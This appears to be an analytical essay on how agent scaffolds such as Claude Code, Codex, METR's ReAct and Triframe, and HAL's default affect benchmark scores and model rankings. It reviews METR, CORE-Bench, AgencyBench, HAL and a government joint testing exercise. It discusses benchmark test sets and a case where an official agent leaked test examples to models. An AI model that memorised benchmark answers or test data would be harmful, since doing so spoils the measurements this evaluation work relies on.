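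METR's side comparison with two outside agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, bears more directly on the quality hypothesis. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model. The ReAct agent had performed very poorly until METR added its own code to cut off long outputs and stop commands that hung. METR concluded that slightly different prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident.

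An evaluator who assembled an agent in an afternoon in 2024 could thus have lost more performance than METR gained from all its tuning. A well-tested shared default would have protected against those faults, which have nothing to do with clever design. But METR built its simplest agent itself rather than using a shared default, and the LangChain agent that did badly was off the shelf.

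## Default scaffolds against the developers' own

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accused METR of underestimating the best AI agents since Claude Code and Codex came out in May 2025. The post argued that much of the progress programmers had noticed that year came from these scaffolds rather than from better models. It claimed that METR tested every model in METR's own scaffold, Inspect, which was "almost certainly worse".

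The post was wrong about Inspect, a framework that AISI created, and wrong that METR had never tried the developers' scaffolds. METR had published a test of Claude Code and Codex two months earlier. The post's authors corrected it after a commenter pointed this out, and a METR researcher writing as LawrenceC confirmed that METR had tested these and other published scaffolds. The suspicion raised in the post was still reasonable. Another commenter found METR's result surprising because Terminal-Bench seems to show large differences between scaffolds, and in one experiment on other tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in a neutral scaffold.

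### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR had already measured time horizons for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. In February 2026, it also measured them for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, on its new set of tasks. It took both scaffolds from Inspect SWE, then added retries for requests that timed out and messages telling the agent how much of its token budget was left.

The developers' scaffolds aren't much more complicated than METR's. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated file-editing tool. Claude Code's main agent also runs in a simple loop, but it can start sub-agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has also tuned its scaffold for its own models. METR built Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning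 model, and now considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

To compare scaffolds, METR had to know how much the result depended on the choice of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes its method, which fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes skilled people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Swapping a few of these tasks for others could easily change GPT-5's time horizon.

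A bootstrap estimates the effect of such swaps without any new tasks. The analyst draws tasks at random from the original set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then calculates both scaffolds' horizons on this sample, notes which is longer, and repeats the process many times. If one scaffold wins in nearly every sample, its lead doesn't depend on a few tasks that happened to favor it.

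Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5. That favors Triframe, but two equally good scaffolds would produce a lead at least this consistent, in either direction, about 29% of the time. By the usual standard, the difference would be significant only if one scaffold won at least about 97.5% of the samples. These percentages measure how consistent a lead is, not how large, so the test could have missed a modest advantage for either developer's scaffold.

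In its failure analysis, METR looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolds and read the transcripts for technical faults. In some cases the scorer had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. Because METR checked only tasks on which the developers' scaffolds had done worse, the corrections could only help those scaffolds, which still did not outperform METR's.

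METR also gave each model the same token budget in both scaffolds, which could have been unfair if the developers' scaffolds needed more. On two models, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed token use about fortyfold but the pass rate by at most 8 points. METR plotted each agent's score against the tokens it had used, and Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code didn't level off as clearly as METR wanted, so it reran that combination with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget. The preliminary horizon barely changed.

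METR lists other limitations. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI optimised for Codex, might do much better in that scaffold than GPT-5 did, although METR doubts that it would more than double the horizon. METR describes its versions of the scaffolds as "rough around the edges", and thinks that prompting the agents not to give up early could have helped moderately.

The transcripts include mistakes that a human user might have caught. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report to a user who didn't exist, for instance offering to commit its changes to git. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of a task with a limited number of queries, it wasted most of them on a script that didn't print the results. METR points out that people mostly use these scaffolds interactively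 and check on the agent's work, whereas its tasks give the agent no human input.

Preliminary signs suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR appears to have compared each developer's scaffold with whichever of its own two suited the model better. If METR had used Triframe for every model, Claude Code might have looked like an improvement for Opus 4.5. The test is good evidence for METR's practice of choosing a scaffold for each model, but weaker evidence for giving every model the same default.

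### CORE-Bench

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results on CORE-Bench are the best-known evidence that default scaffolds aren't neutral. Its team ran every model in a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, which they built with Hugging Face's smolagents library so that they could swap models easily. In December 2025, the team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, but 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in a scaffold based on Claude Code. The benchmark had 45 tasks, so the gap is about 16 tasks, or nearly four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

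Other models changed less. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 33% in CORE-Agent to 47% in Claude Code, and Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62%. Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and almost 10 points less in Claude Code, a difference of about four tasks that could be due to chance. In a comparison of coding scaffolds, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) estimate that a 45-task test detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

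Even so, the choice of scaffold changed the ranking. With CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold, the newer Opus 4.5 scored 9 points below Opus 4.1, but with Claude Code it scored far above Opus 4.1.

The team also found that the grader had rejected valid answers on eight tasks and that a ninth task had become impossible. Correcting these errors raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95%. The fair comparison is still 78% against 42%, because both scores come from the original grading.

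The team offered two possible explanations for the jump. Anthropic might have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might hold stronger ones back.

Later results on a corrected set of 39 tasks fit neither explanation well. The table gives the accuracies from *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, where the developer's own scaffold is Claude Code for the Opus models and Codex for GPT-5.4. OpenCode is an open-source scaffold that works with models from many companies.

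| Model | Developer's own | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3 | 82.1 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 94.9 | Not reported | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 97.4 | 84.6 | Not reported |

Opus 4.5's gain from Claude Code shrank from 36 points to 8 points, which is three tasks. Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so it is unlikely that the instructions held back strong models in general. But GPT-5.4 solved 17 fewer tasks in CORE-Agent than in Codex.

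The tasks and the grading both changed between the two comparisons, so it isn't clear why Opus 4.5's gap shrank. The scaffolds also had different time limits, with five hours per task for CORE-Agent and 45 minutes for the others. The shorter limit made Claude Code look worse than it was. Five of its seven failures were timeouts, including one in which Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer. Another difference favored Claude Code, because the Opus models ran with extended reasoning there and without it in CORE-Agent.

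The logs show that the same model finds answers differently in different scaffolds. Some CORE-Bench questions are about a figure, but the agent can often get the answer from the code's printed output. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified code and 3% from rendered figures. In CORE-Agent, it took 21% from text and 31% from figures. The contrast was sharper for GPT-5.4, which looked at figures in 1% of runs in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent. Reading a figure worked 93% of the time if the code had run cleanly, but only about half the time if the agent had given up on the original code.

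CORE-Agent also fixed broken code directly less often than Codex, 49% of the time compared with 82%. Agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote the code from scratch. Agents may rewrite more often on harder tasks, which would exaggerate the benefit of direct fixes, but the gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where the researchers saw both strategies.

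Part of CORE-Agent's shortfall may come from a fault in its setup. On one task, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent found that the links to its data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. It searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex and OpenCode, GPT-5.4 reached the code, hit a crash and fixed it. Opus 4.6 found the same kind of broken links in CORE-Agent but repaired them and passed. Some models fail a task because of a fault like this, while others only need a few extra steps, so a scaffold can seem to suit one model when that model is simply better at working around the scaffold's bugs.

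### AgencyBench

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long projects such as building a board game. It ran six of the models on 10 of its 32 scenarios in three scaffolds, which were its own and Anthropic's and OpenAI's kits for building agents. The table gives the average percentage of the grading criteria met.

| Model | Li and colleagues' scaffold | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
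|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's kit and went from well behind GPT-5.2 to well ahead of it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking lost 12.8 points in OpenAI's kit. Li and colleagues describe a "home-field advantage" for models in their developers' scaffolds, but only Opus 4.5 clearly shows one. GPT-5.2 gained just 1.3 points in OpenAI's kit, which is almost no evidence either way, because with ten scenarios, a change from 0% to 50% on one of them moves the average by 5 points.

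Anthropic's kit also helped GLM-4.6 and MiniMax M2, two models from other companies. Li and colleagues suggest that its structured prompts may suit these models, or that their developers may have trained them to work with it. Anthropic's kit might also be a better scaffold than the neutral one for about half of the models.

### Why METR and CORE-Bench disagree

The quality of the neutral scaffold probably explains most of the disagreement. METR has worked on its scaffolds for years and picks one to suit each model, whereas CORE-Agent was a single scaffold for every model. The GPT-5.4 results support this explanation. In OpenCode, which is also neutral, GPT-5.4 scored 84.6% with high reasoning, much closer to its 97.4% in Codex than to its 51.3% in CORE-Agent with medium reasoning. Most of the 44-point gap therefore seems to come from weaknesses of CORE-Agent with this model that a better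 neutral scaffold could avoid.

A smaller gap remains on the corrected tasks, where the developers' scaffolds beat OpenCode by three tasks for Opus 4.5, four for Opus 4.6 and five for GPT-5.4, all with the same 45-minute limit. The gap averages about 10 points, although OpenCode ran without reasoning for at least one model, Opus 4.6.

The comparison also depends on the tasks. CORE-Bench agents spend much of their effort installing old software and finding numbers in someone else's results, so a habit of looking at figures can hurt their performance. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and security, where long, elaborate prompts for working in a large codebase may be less useful.

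METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, which could explain why these scaffolds did no better in its test. The AgencyBench results fit this explanation, since a simulated user there tells the agent which requirements it has missed, and Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points. But CORE-Bench agents work unattended, like METR's, and Opus 4.5 made its largest gain there. Interactive design can't be the main explanation unless it is a greater handicap on METR's tasks than on CORE-Bench's.

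The amount of work put into connecting each scaffold may also have contributed to the difference. METR made only minor changes to ready-made versions of Claude Code and Codex. Carlini also used Claude Code, but in a scaffold he wrote for CORE-Bench, and people trying to raise a score on one benchmark often tune their prompts to it.

### Smaller differences in later coding tests

Tests of newer models on coding tasks gave results closer to METR's. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 80 private tasks, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in a neutral one called deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. The confidence interval for the Opus comparison runs from a 10-point deficit for Anthropic's scaffold to a 7.5-point lead, so the test could have missed a moderate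 effect in either direction.

The Opus average combines two opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold trailed by 9 points on 61 tasks from real code repositories and led by 24 on 19 programming-contest problems. One would expect the reverse from a scaffold designed for working in repositories. Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the data and treats it as a pattern for a new experiment to test. Each run had a 20-minute limit. In 22 of the 81 runs that reached it, the agent had already written a correct solution, and Arjmandi counted these runs as successes. Counting all timeouts as failures would have changed the scores.

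Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode solved 38. On 391 easier tasks, Claude Code scored 95.1%, about 2 points more than each of the other two. That lead is small, but scores this high left little room for a larger one.

### Training models inside their own scaffolds

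Training may give a model an advantage in its developer's own scaffold. The developer can have the model attempt thousands of tasks in that scaffold and reinforce the attempts that succeed. The model then learns the scaffold's tools, file-editing format and method of shortening long conversations. In a neutral scaffold, the model has to do the same work with unfamiliar tools.

OpenAI has said that it trains its Codex models with its own scaffold. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes GPT-5-Codex as a version of GPT-5 further optimised for agentic coding in Codex. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) calls that model its first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's Gabriel Chua as saying that Codex models "are trained in the presence of the harness",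 which Willison had not seen anyone inside OpenAI acknowledge before. The evidence that Anthropic does the same is much more indirect, and the CORE-Bench team offered the idea only as a hypothesis.

Such training can make a model worse in other scaffolds. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's transcripts lost up to 29 points in another, while the scores of models without this fine-tuning varied far less. The effect may be much smaller in large commercial models, which companies train on many kinds of data.

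METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the best evidence that a developer's own scaffold may not outperform other scaffolds. If any model performs best in its developer's scaffold, this one should have done so in Codex. Instead, METR estimated its time horizon at under an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction, a feature OpenAI had trained the model to use, also seemed to do worse than METR's. METR couldn't run the three scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the size of the gap is unreliable. OpenAI had assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool it knew would drastically improve performance. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for slightly different kinds of work, and says that METR's compaction scaffold had received much less development than its main one.

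The size of the home advantage therefore remains uncertain, and it may differ between developers. If it does, even a neutral default such as react() could favour some models. Suppose that react() lowers a model's score by 15 points if its developer trained it mainly in one scaffold, but by only 3 points if its developer used many. A comparison under react() would then favour the second model by 12 points. If American companies train their models mainly in one scaffold more often than Chinese companies do, the plain loop that CAISI uses could make the gap between their models look smaller than it is. A scaffold badly matched to DeepSeek might have the opposite effect. Nobody has published enough about training to show which applies.

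Evaluators could easily test each model in its developer's scaffold, since Inspect can already run both Claude Code and Codex. Attackers can download these scaffolds too. But a developer's scaffold doesn't reliably show a model's best performance either. The CORE-Bench researchers found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of OpenAI's Codex than in the later version 0.130.0, where the model ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much. An evaluator who installed the newer version would have underestimated GPT-5.1.

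## Pooled results across many models and scaffolds

Judging whether a scaffold effect is typical requires results from many models on many tasks, with more than one scaffold for each. A group at Princeton runs the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), which publishes such results. Its first release covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000.

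HAL has its own evaluation framework, and most of the scaffolds it runs are specialists, each designed for one benchmark, such as CORE-Agent for CORE-Bench. HAL also has a general-purpose agent, the HAL Generalist, which keeps the same prompts and tools on every benchmark. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT, who analysed HAL's data in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), explain that this agent takes every action, including web searches, by writing Python code. An evaluator could run it unchanged on a new benchmark, which makes it HAL's default scaffold.

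### HAL's default against specialist scaffolds

HAL compared its default scaffold with a specialist one in 12 configurations on each of two benchmarks. The specialist SWE-agent won 11 of the 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software problems, and CORE-Agent won 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. If two scaffolds were equally good, one of them would win 11 or more of 12 comparisons less than 1% of the time, and 9 or more about 15% of the time. The actual probabilities are somewhat higher, because the models all faced the same tasks and some of the 12 configurations were the same model with a different amount of reasoning. The default scaffold probably does lower scores on the software problems, and there is weaker evidence that it does so on CORE-Bench Hard.

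HAL's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* lists scores on CORE-Bench Hard of 44% (20 tasks) with CORE-Agent and 29% (13 tasks) with HAL's default scaffold. For a single model, that difference could be due to chance. But Sonnet 4.5 also reached 62% in Claude Code, possibly with a different reasoning setting, so an evaluator who ran only the default would have reported less than half of that score.

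The default was also cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, and spending less may explain part of its deficit. The dollar figures exaggerate the difference on the software problems, because HAL counted cached text at full price for SWE-agent, although the provider billed it at a discount.

These results bear on the blind-spot hypothesis but hardly on the quality hypothesis, because HAL's specialist scaffolds come from people who knew the benchmark well, and HAL has no hastily written scaffold to compare with its default. Gundlach and colleagues add that the specialist scaffolds may be "overfit" to their benchmarks, in which case their lead would shrink on new tasks.

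A specialist agent can also score higher because it shows the model test data. For τ-bench, HAL first used an agent from the benchmark's official repository that gives the model some worked examples. HAL's team had spent about $1,000 on the runs when an automated check of the logs revealed that the examples came from the test itself, so the team threw the results out. Anyone else who ran that official agent unchanged would have overstated every model's score, so a shared default can overstate scores as well as understate them.

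### Do different scaffolds rank models alike?

*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, published in October 2026, uses 29,923 attempts from HAL's public data to estimate how well a ranking under one scaffold predicts the ranking under another. The data cover 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model, and 13 scaffolds. The measure, inter-scaffold reliability, borrows from the way psychologists check whether two examiners rank the same candidates alike, with scaffolds in the role of examiners:

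inter-scaffold reliability = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + R/n)

Here M is the variance due to consistent differences between models, and S is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. T is the variance due to some models being better at particular tasks, R is the remaining variance, including chance, and n is the number of tasks. T counts towards agreement because both scaffolds run the same tasks. A scaffold effect that is the same for every model doesn't enter the formula.

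Reliability can fall because the models are closer together, even when the scaffolds are no worse. As an invented example, suppose there are so many tasks that T/n and R/n are negligible, and that the fit between model and scaffold varies with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the models themselves differ by a standard deviation of 8 points, reliability is 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64. If they differ by only 4 points, it falls to 16/(16 + 36), or 0.31, because the same scaffold effects reorder the models more often.

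The table gives the estimated reliability for each benchmark. The last column converts it into the chance that two randomly chosen models keep their order when the scaffold changes, where 50% means the order is random. The conversion, ½ + arcsin(reliability)/π, assumes that the effects are normally distributed.

| Benchmark | Models | Model–scaffold pairs tested | Inter-scaffold reliability | Chance that two models keep their order |
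|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 56 | 0.83 | 81% |
| SciCode | 17 | 37 | 0.75 | 77% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 25 | 0.57 | 69% |
| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 42 | 0.55 | 68% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 26 | 0.50 | 67% |
| USACO | 13 | 14 | 0.39 | 63% |
| GAIA | 21 | 34 | 0.33 | 61% |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 30 | 0.29 | 59% |
| Online Mind2Web | 13 | 23 | 0.21 | 57% |

These are average estimates. The paper's headline range of 0.15 to 0.85 uses medians instead, and the 95% intervals around those medians are very wide. Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, has the lowest median. Its interval runs from 0.004 to 0.58, or about a 50% to 70% chance that two models keep their order. For CORE-Bench Hard, the interval runs from 0.63 to 0.95, or a 72% to 90% chance.

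Some rows rest on very little data. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has 13 models, two scaffolds and 14 model-scaffold pairs, so only one model ran under both scaffolds. SWE-bench Verified Mini has two such models, although HAL's paper reports 12 comparisons there, which suggests that the runs were selected or labelled differently in the two analyses. The τ-bench row includes the agent that HAL discarded for showing models the test. SciCode's 0.75 offers little reassurance because every model scored below 10%, so the ranking depends on six or fewer successes per model.

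### What this means for a single default

On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, so an evaluator who adopted either as the default could have favoured one company without knowing it. Adding tasks wouldn't have helped, since *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking there only from 0.148 to 0.153. The estimated gain was no more than about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks.

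In the same data, rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold are very consistent, with reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99. Testing every model under one default scaffold would therefore produce a stable leaderboard that is sound as a ranking of agents. Results from that one scaffold cannot show whether the leaderboard also ranks the models soundly, which depends on the benchmark.

CORE-Bench Hard shows that high average reliability across scaffolds can hide a reversal among the models people care most about. This benchmark has the highest inter-scaffold reliability of all, but Gundlach and colleagues found a clearly negative correlation between its model rankings under CORE-Agent and Claude Code. Both findings can be right because the 34 models include weak ones that do badly under any scaffold, which makes the overall order stable, while HAL ran Claude Code only with Claude models,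 which were much closer to each other. Of the six possible pairs among Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, four swap order between the two scaffolds. A single default scaffold on CORE-Bench would probably separate strong models from weak ones correctly but could still rank the wrong model first.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the scores themselves are too high or too low. On ScienceAgentBench, Gundlach and colleagues found that every model they compared was more accurate and cheaper to run with a self-debugging scaffold than with HAL's default. Such a default would understate every model's score, even if it ranked the models correctly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* finds that absolute scores are consistently less reliable than rankings, with reliability near zero on several benchmarks, and advises against using HAL's data for absolute scores.

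### Which tasks a scaffold misses

One pooled estimate comes close to measuring a shared blind spot. It measures how much easier or harder a task gets under a particular scaffold for all the models that use it. Bad luck in a single run is unlikely to explain this effect, because it would have to affect many models on the same task. The effect has an estimated standard deviation of 1.03 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. A model that would pass a task half the time under a typical scaffold would pass about 26% of the time under one that is a standard deviation worse for that task.

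The corresponding figure for models, which measures how unusually good or bad a model is at a particular task, is 0.88. The study estimates an 84% probability that the scaffold effect is larger. So the choice of scaffold may affect which tasks get solved at least as much as the choice of model does, even when total scores barely change. The estimate shares the weaknesses of its data, and in particular can't distinguish a scaffold that keeps models from showing their ability on some tasks from one that leaks the answers to others.

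ReCreate gives a more direct count, from GPT-4o's attempts at 300 software issues with five scaffolds. At least one scaffold resolved 184 of the issues, and the best single scaffold resolved 147, 37 fewer.

The repeat-run correction could remove much or all of that gap. Suppose the best scaffold solves some issues every time and others half the time. Running it five times instead of once raises the expected number of issues solved at least once by about 0.47 for each issue in the second group. If that group had 79 issues, about a quarter of the 300, repeat runs alone would produce the whole gain of 37.

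That many coin flips is plausible. If a quarter of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified behaved this way, the best and worst of ten runs would typically differ by about 3.5 points, which is within the run-to-run range that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found there. The comparison is rough because those runs used different models. Some of the 37 issues probably do need a different scaffold, but the count could be 37 even if none did. Running the best scaffold five times would have settled the question with the same number of attempts.

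An evaluator should run the default scaffold more often if luck explains the gap, but repeated runs will keep missing the same issues if the scaffold explains it.

### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues report that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. Their initial regression predicted scores from the benchmark and the cost of the run, and explained about 52% of the variation after adjusting for the number of variables. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. They treat the result as a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their direction.

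The comparison is biased towards scaffolds. Most scaffolds in HAL appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each of them to the benchmark it was built for, while each model gets a single effect across all benchmarks. A model that is excellent at coding and poor at browsing therefore looks average, but a good coding scaffold gets a high estimate because it was run only on coding.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* separates these effects and gives even odds on whether models or scaffolds have the larger general effect. The standard deviations of the general effects, in log-odds, are 0.78 for models and 0.79 for scaffolds, with an interval for scaffolds of 0.06 to 1.74. When the scaffold's effect on particular benchmarks is added to its general effect, as the MIT regression in effect does, the total is larger than the general effect of models. The two analyses therefore don't really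 conflict, and the stronger claim depends on what counts as a scaffold effect.

Controlling for price raises another problem, because the scaffold partly determines the price. A scaffold that runs the model for many more steps costs more, so controlling for price removes some of the scaffold's effect on the score. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to the scaffold or the model's quality. OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release, which would have changed its performance at a given price without changing its answers.

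Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that moving from a general to a specialist scaffold can make a given accuracy up to about 100 times cheaper. AI prices at fixed performance fall roughly tenfold a year, so that would equal two years of progress. This estimate is for the strongest case and compares the cheapest results under each scaffold, which may come from different models. All the results are also relative to HAL's default scaffold, and they point out that the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline that couldn't use tools.

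### Do the effects shrink as models improve?

If better models needed less help, default scaffolds would become a smaller problem as models improved. The narrowing gaps between scaffolds on SWE-bench may not show this, because published collections of scores, including the one in the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, mix different models, teams and settings. The gaps may also have narrowed because scaffold builders copied each other or stopped publishing bad scaffolds.

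The highest scores on the benchmark are also close to the maximum. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in September 2026 with mini-SWE-agent, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI scored 96.4% and 96.2%, so a better scaffold could add at most 3 or 4 points to any of these. By contrast, HAL's page *Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025)* lists 24% with HAL's default scaffold on SWE-bench Verified Mini, which left up to 76 points for a better scaffold to gain.

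One way to correct for this is to compare odds instead of percentage points, as Gundlach and colleagues do. A rise from 95% to 97% multiplies the odds of success by 1.7, as does a rise from 50% to 63%, so a 2-point gap near the top may reflect a scaffold effect as strong as a 13-point gap in the middle. The narrowing on SWE-bench does mean that an evaluator will lose fewer points, but it is much weaker evidence that scaffolds have stopped mattering on harder tasks. In the GAIA experiment, the effect didn't clearly shrink for stronger models.

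Small scaffold effects can still reorder models with nearly equal scores. The top three models on the Vals AI list are within 0.8 points of each other, or four tasks out of 500, so a scaffold that gave one of them a one-point advantage could put it first. As the top models' scores get closer, a poor default scaffold may matter less for estimating a model's score but more for ranking models.

Gundlach and colleagues say that HAL's data don't cover enough time to show whether scaffolds have improved or how much more they could improve.

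### Scaffolds were not assigned at random

HAL did not run every model under every scaffold, and the missing combinations were determined by cost and convenience rather than at random. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected the runs to cost about $20,000, so the most expensive model is missing from the benchmark where scaffolds seem to matter most. The analysis covers 142 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and leaves out another 44 runs that belong to incomplete comparisons.

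The pairings can also confound a scaffold's effect with a model's. Claude Haiku 4.5 has scores from CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench Hard, HAL's default on GAIA, and the self-debugging scaffold on ScienceAgentBench. Its scores of 56% on GAIA and 11% on CORE-Bench Hard therefore differ in both task and scaffold. Claude Code's excellent results come only from Claude models, so they can't show how much is due to the scaffold. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds each appear on only one benchmark, and Online Mind2Web has no results for HAL's default.

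Statistical models can use the existing overlaps to estimate how large scaffold effects tend to be, but they can't reliably predict how a particular AI model would have performed under a scaffold it never ran with. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* states that its data don't support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another. Most of HAL's results also come from single runs.

HAL's own paper, the MIT regression and the reliability study also all draw on HAL's runs, so their agreement that scaffolds matter is closer to one finding than to three. HAL's agents call OpenAI's models through an older interface, although a newer one handles some tasks better, and this could affect all three analyses. If the older interface lowers those models' scores by a few points under every scaffold, comparing HAL's scaffolds won't reveal it.

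The figures also don't apply to Inspect's react(), which HAL didn't run. The pooled data make it likely that some plain defaults miss tasks that other scaffolds solve, but they don't measure how many tasks react() misses.

A small crossed experiment, with every model run under every scaffold, could directly measure how much scores vary by chance between repeat runs and how much a scaffold's effect depends on the model. HAL spent about $1.84 per attempt on average. At that rate, testing five models under three scaffolds, with three runs each on 50 tasks, would take 2,250 attempts and cost about $4,100. Current models and longer tasks could easily multiply that cost.

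## Joint tests by government institutes and readings of transcripts

In July 2025, government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission published their third joint testing exercise, on AI agents. In its cybersecurity part, three teams ran the same hacking tasks on the same models in Inspect with the same scaffold, much as separate evaluators do when they all keep a default scaffold. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a summary, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, which first appeared in 2025.

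UK AISI led this part and ran the tests with the EU AI Office and an Australian team. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the logs. The institutes cared more about how to test agents than about how well the two models did. They called the models, both openly released, Model E and Model F instead of naming them. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and InterCode, which has 79 easier ones.

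The teams used a version of Cybench and accompanying agents that CAISI had written. The models had a shell, Python, a text editor and a give_up tool for abandoning a task, so the scaffold was not an unmodified react(), which supplies only submit(). Each model attempted every task ten times, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

### Varying one setting at a time

Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, even for Model E, which had reached the original limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Seah and colleagues also used the logs to simulate smaller budgets, counting a success only if the attempt had used fewer tokens than the simulated limit. Neither model gained much from budgets above 1 million tokens.

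This is weaker evidence for Model F, which usually quit its failed attempts long before the limit, so its results don't show what it would have done with the remaining tokens. There are also no results for Model F on Cybench at 5 million tokens.

The teams then tried two other prompts, one asking for chain-of-thought reasoning and the other asking for step-by-step reasoning and including a worked example. Neither beat the baseline prompt. On InterCode, Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with the first and 62.8% with the second, while Model F fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. A pooled analysis of both models and both benchmarks found no significant effect of the prompt. But with 790 attempts per score, the standard error of a difference on InterCode is at most about 2.5 points, so the larger drops are probably not due to chance. On Cybench, the reported averages were all between 7.7% and 10.5%.

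Scores also fell when the teams removed either the Python tool or the shell tools, though again not significantly in the pooled analysis. Both programs were still installed in the sandbox, and the models soon found that they could run Python from the shell, or shell commands from a Python script. Their instructions still listed the missing tool, and they sometimes tried to call it. Working around the missing Python tool raised token use on InterCode about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so a tight token cap could have made the models fail tasks they otherwise solved.

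Temperature was the only setting with a significant effect. At the highest temperature, Model E made about 142% more distinct tool calls on InterCode than at the lowest, and scored 39% lower. Model F changed much less, possibly because its other sampling settings already kept it from choosing unlikely words. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake.

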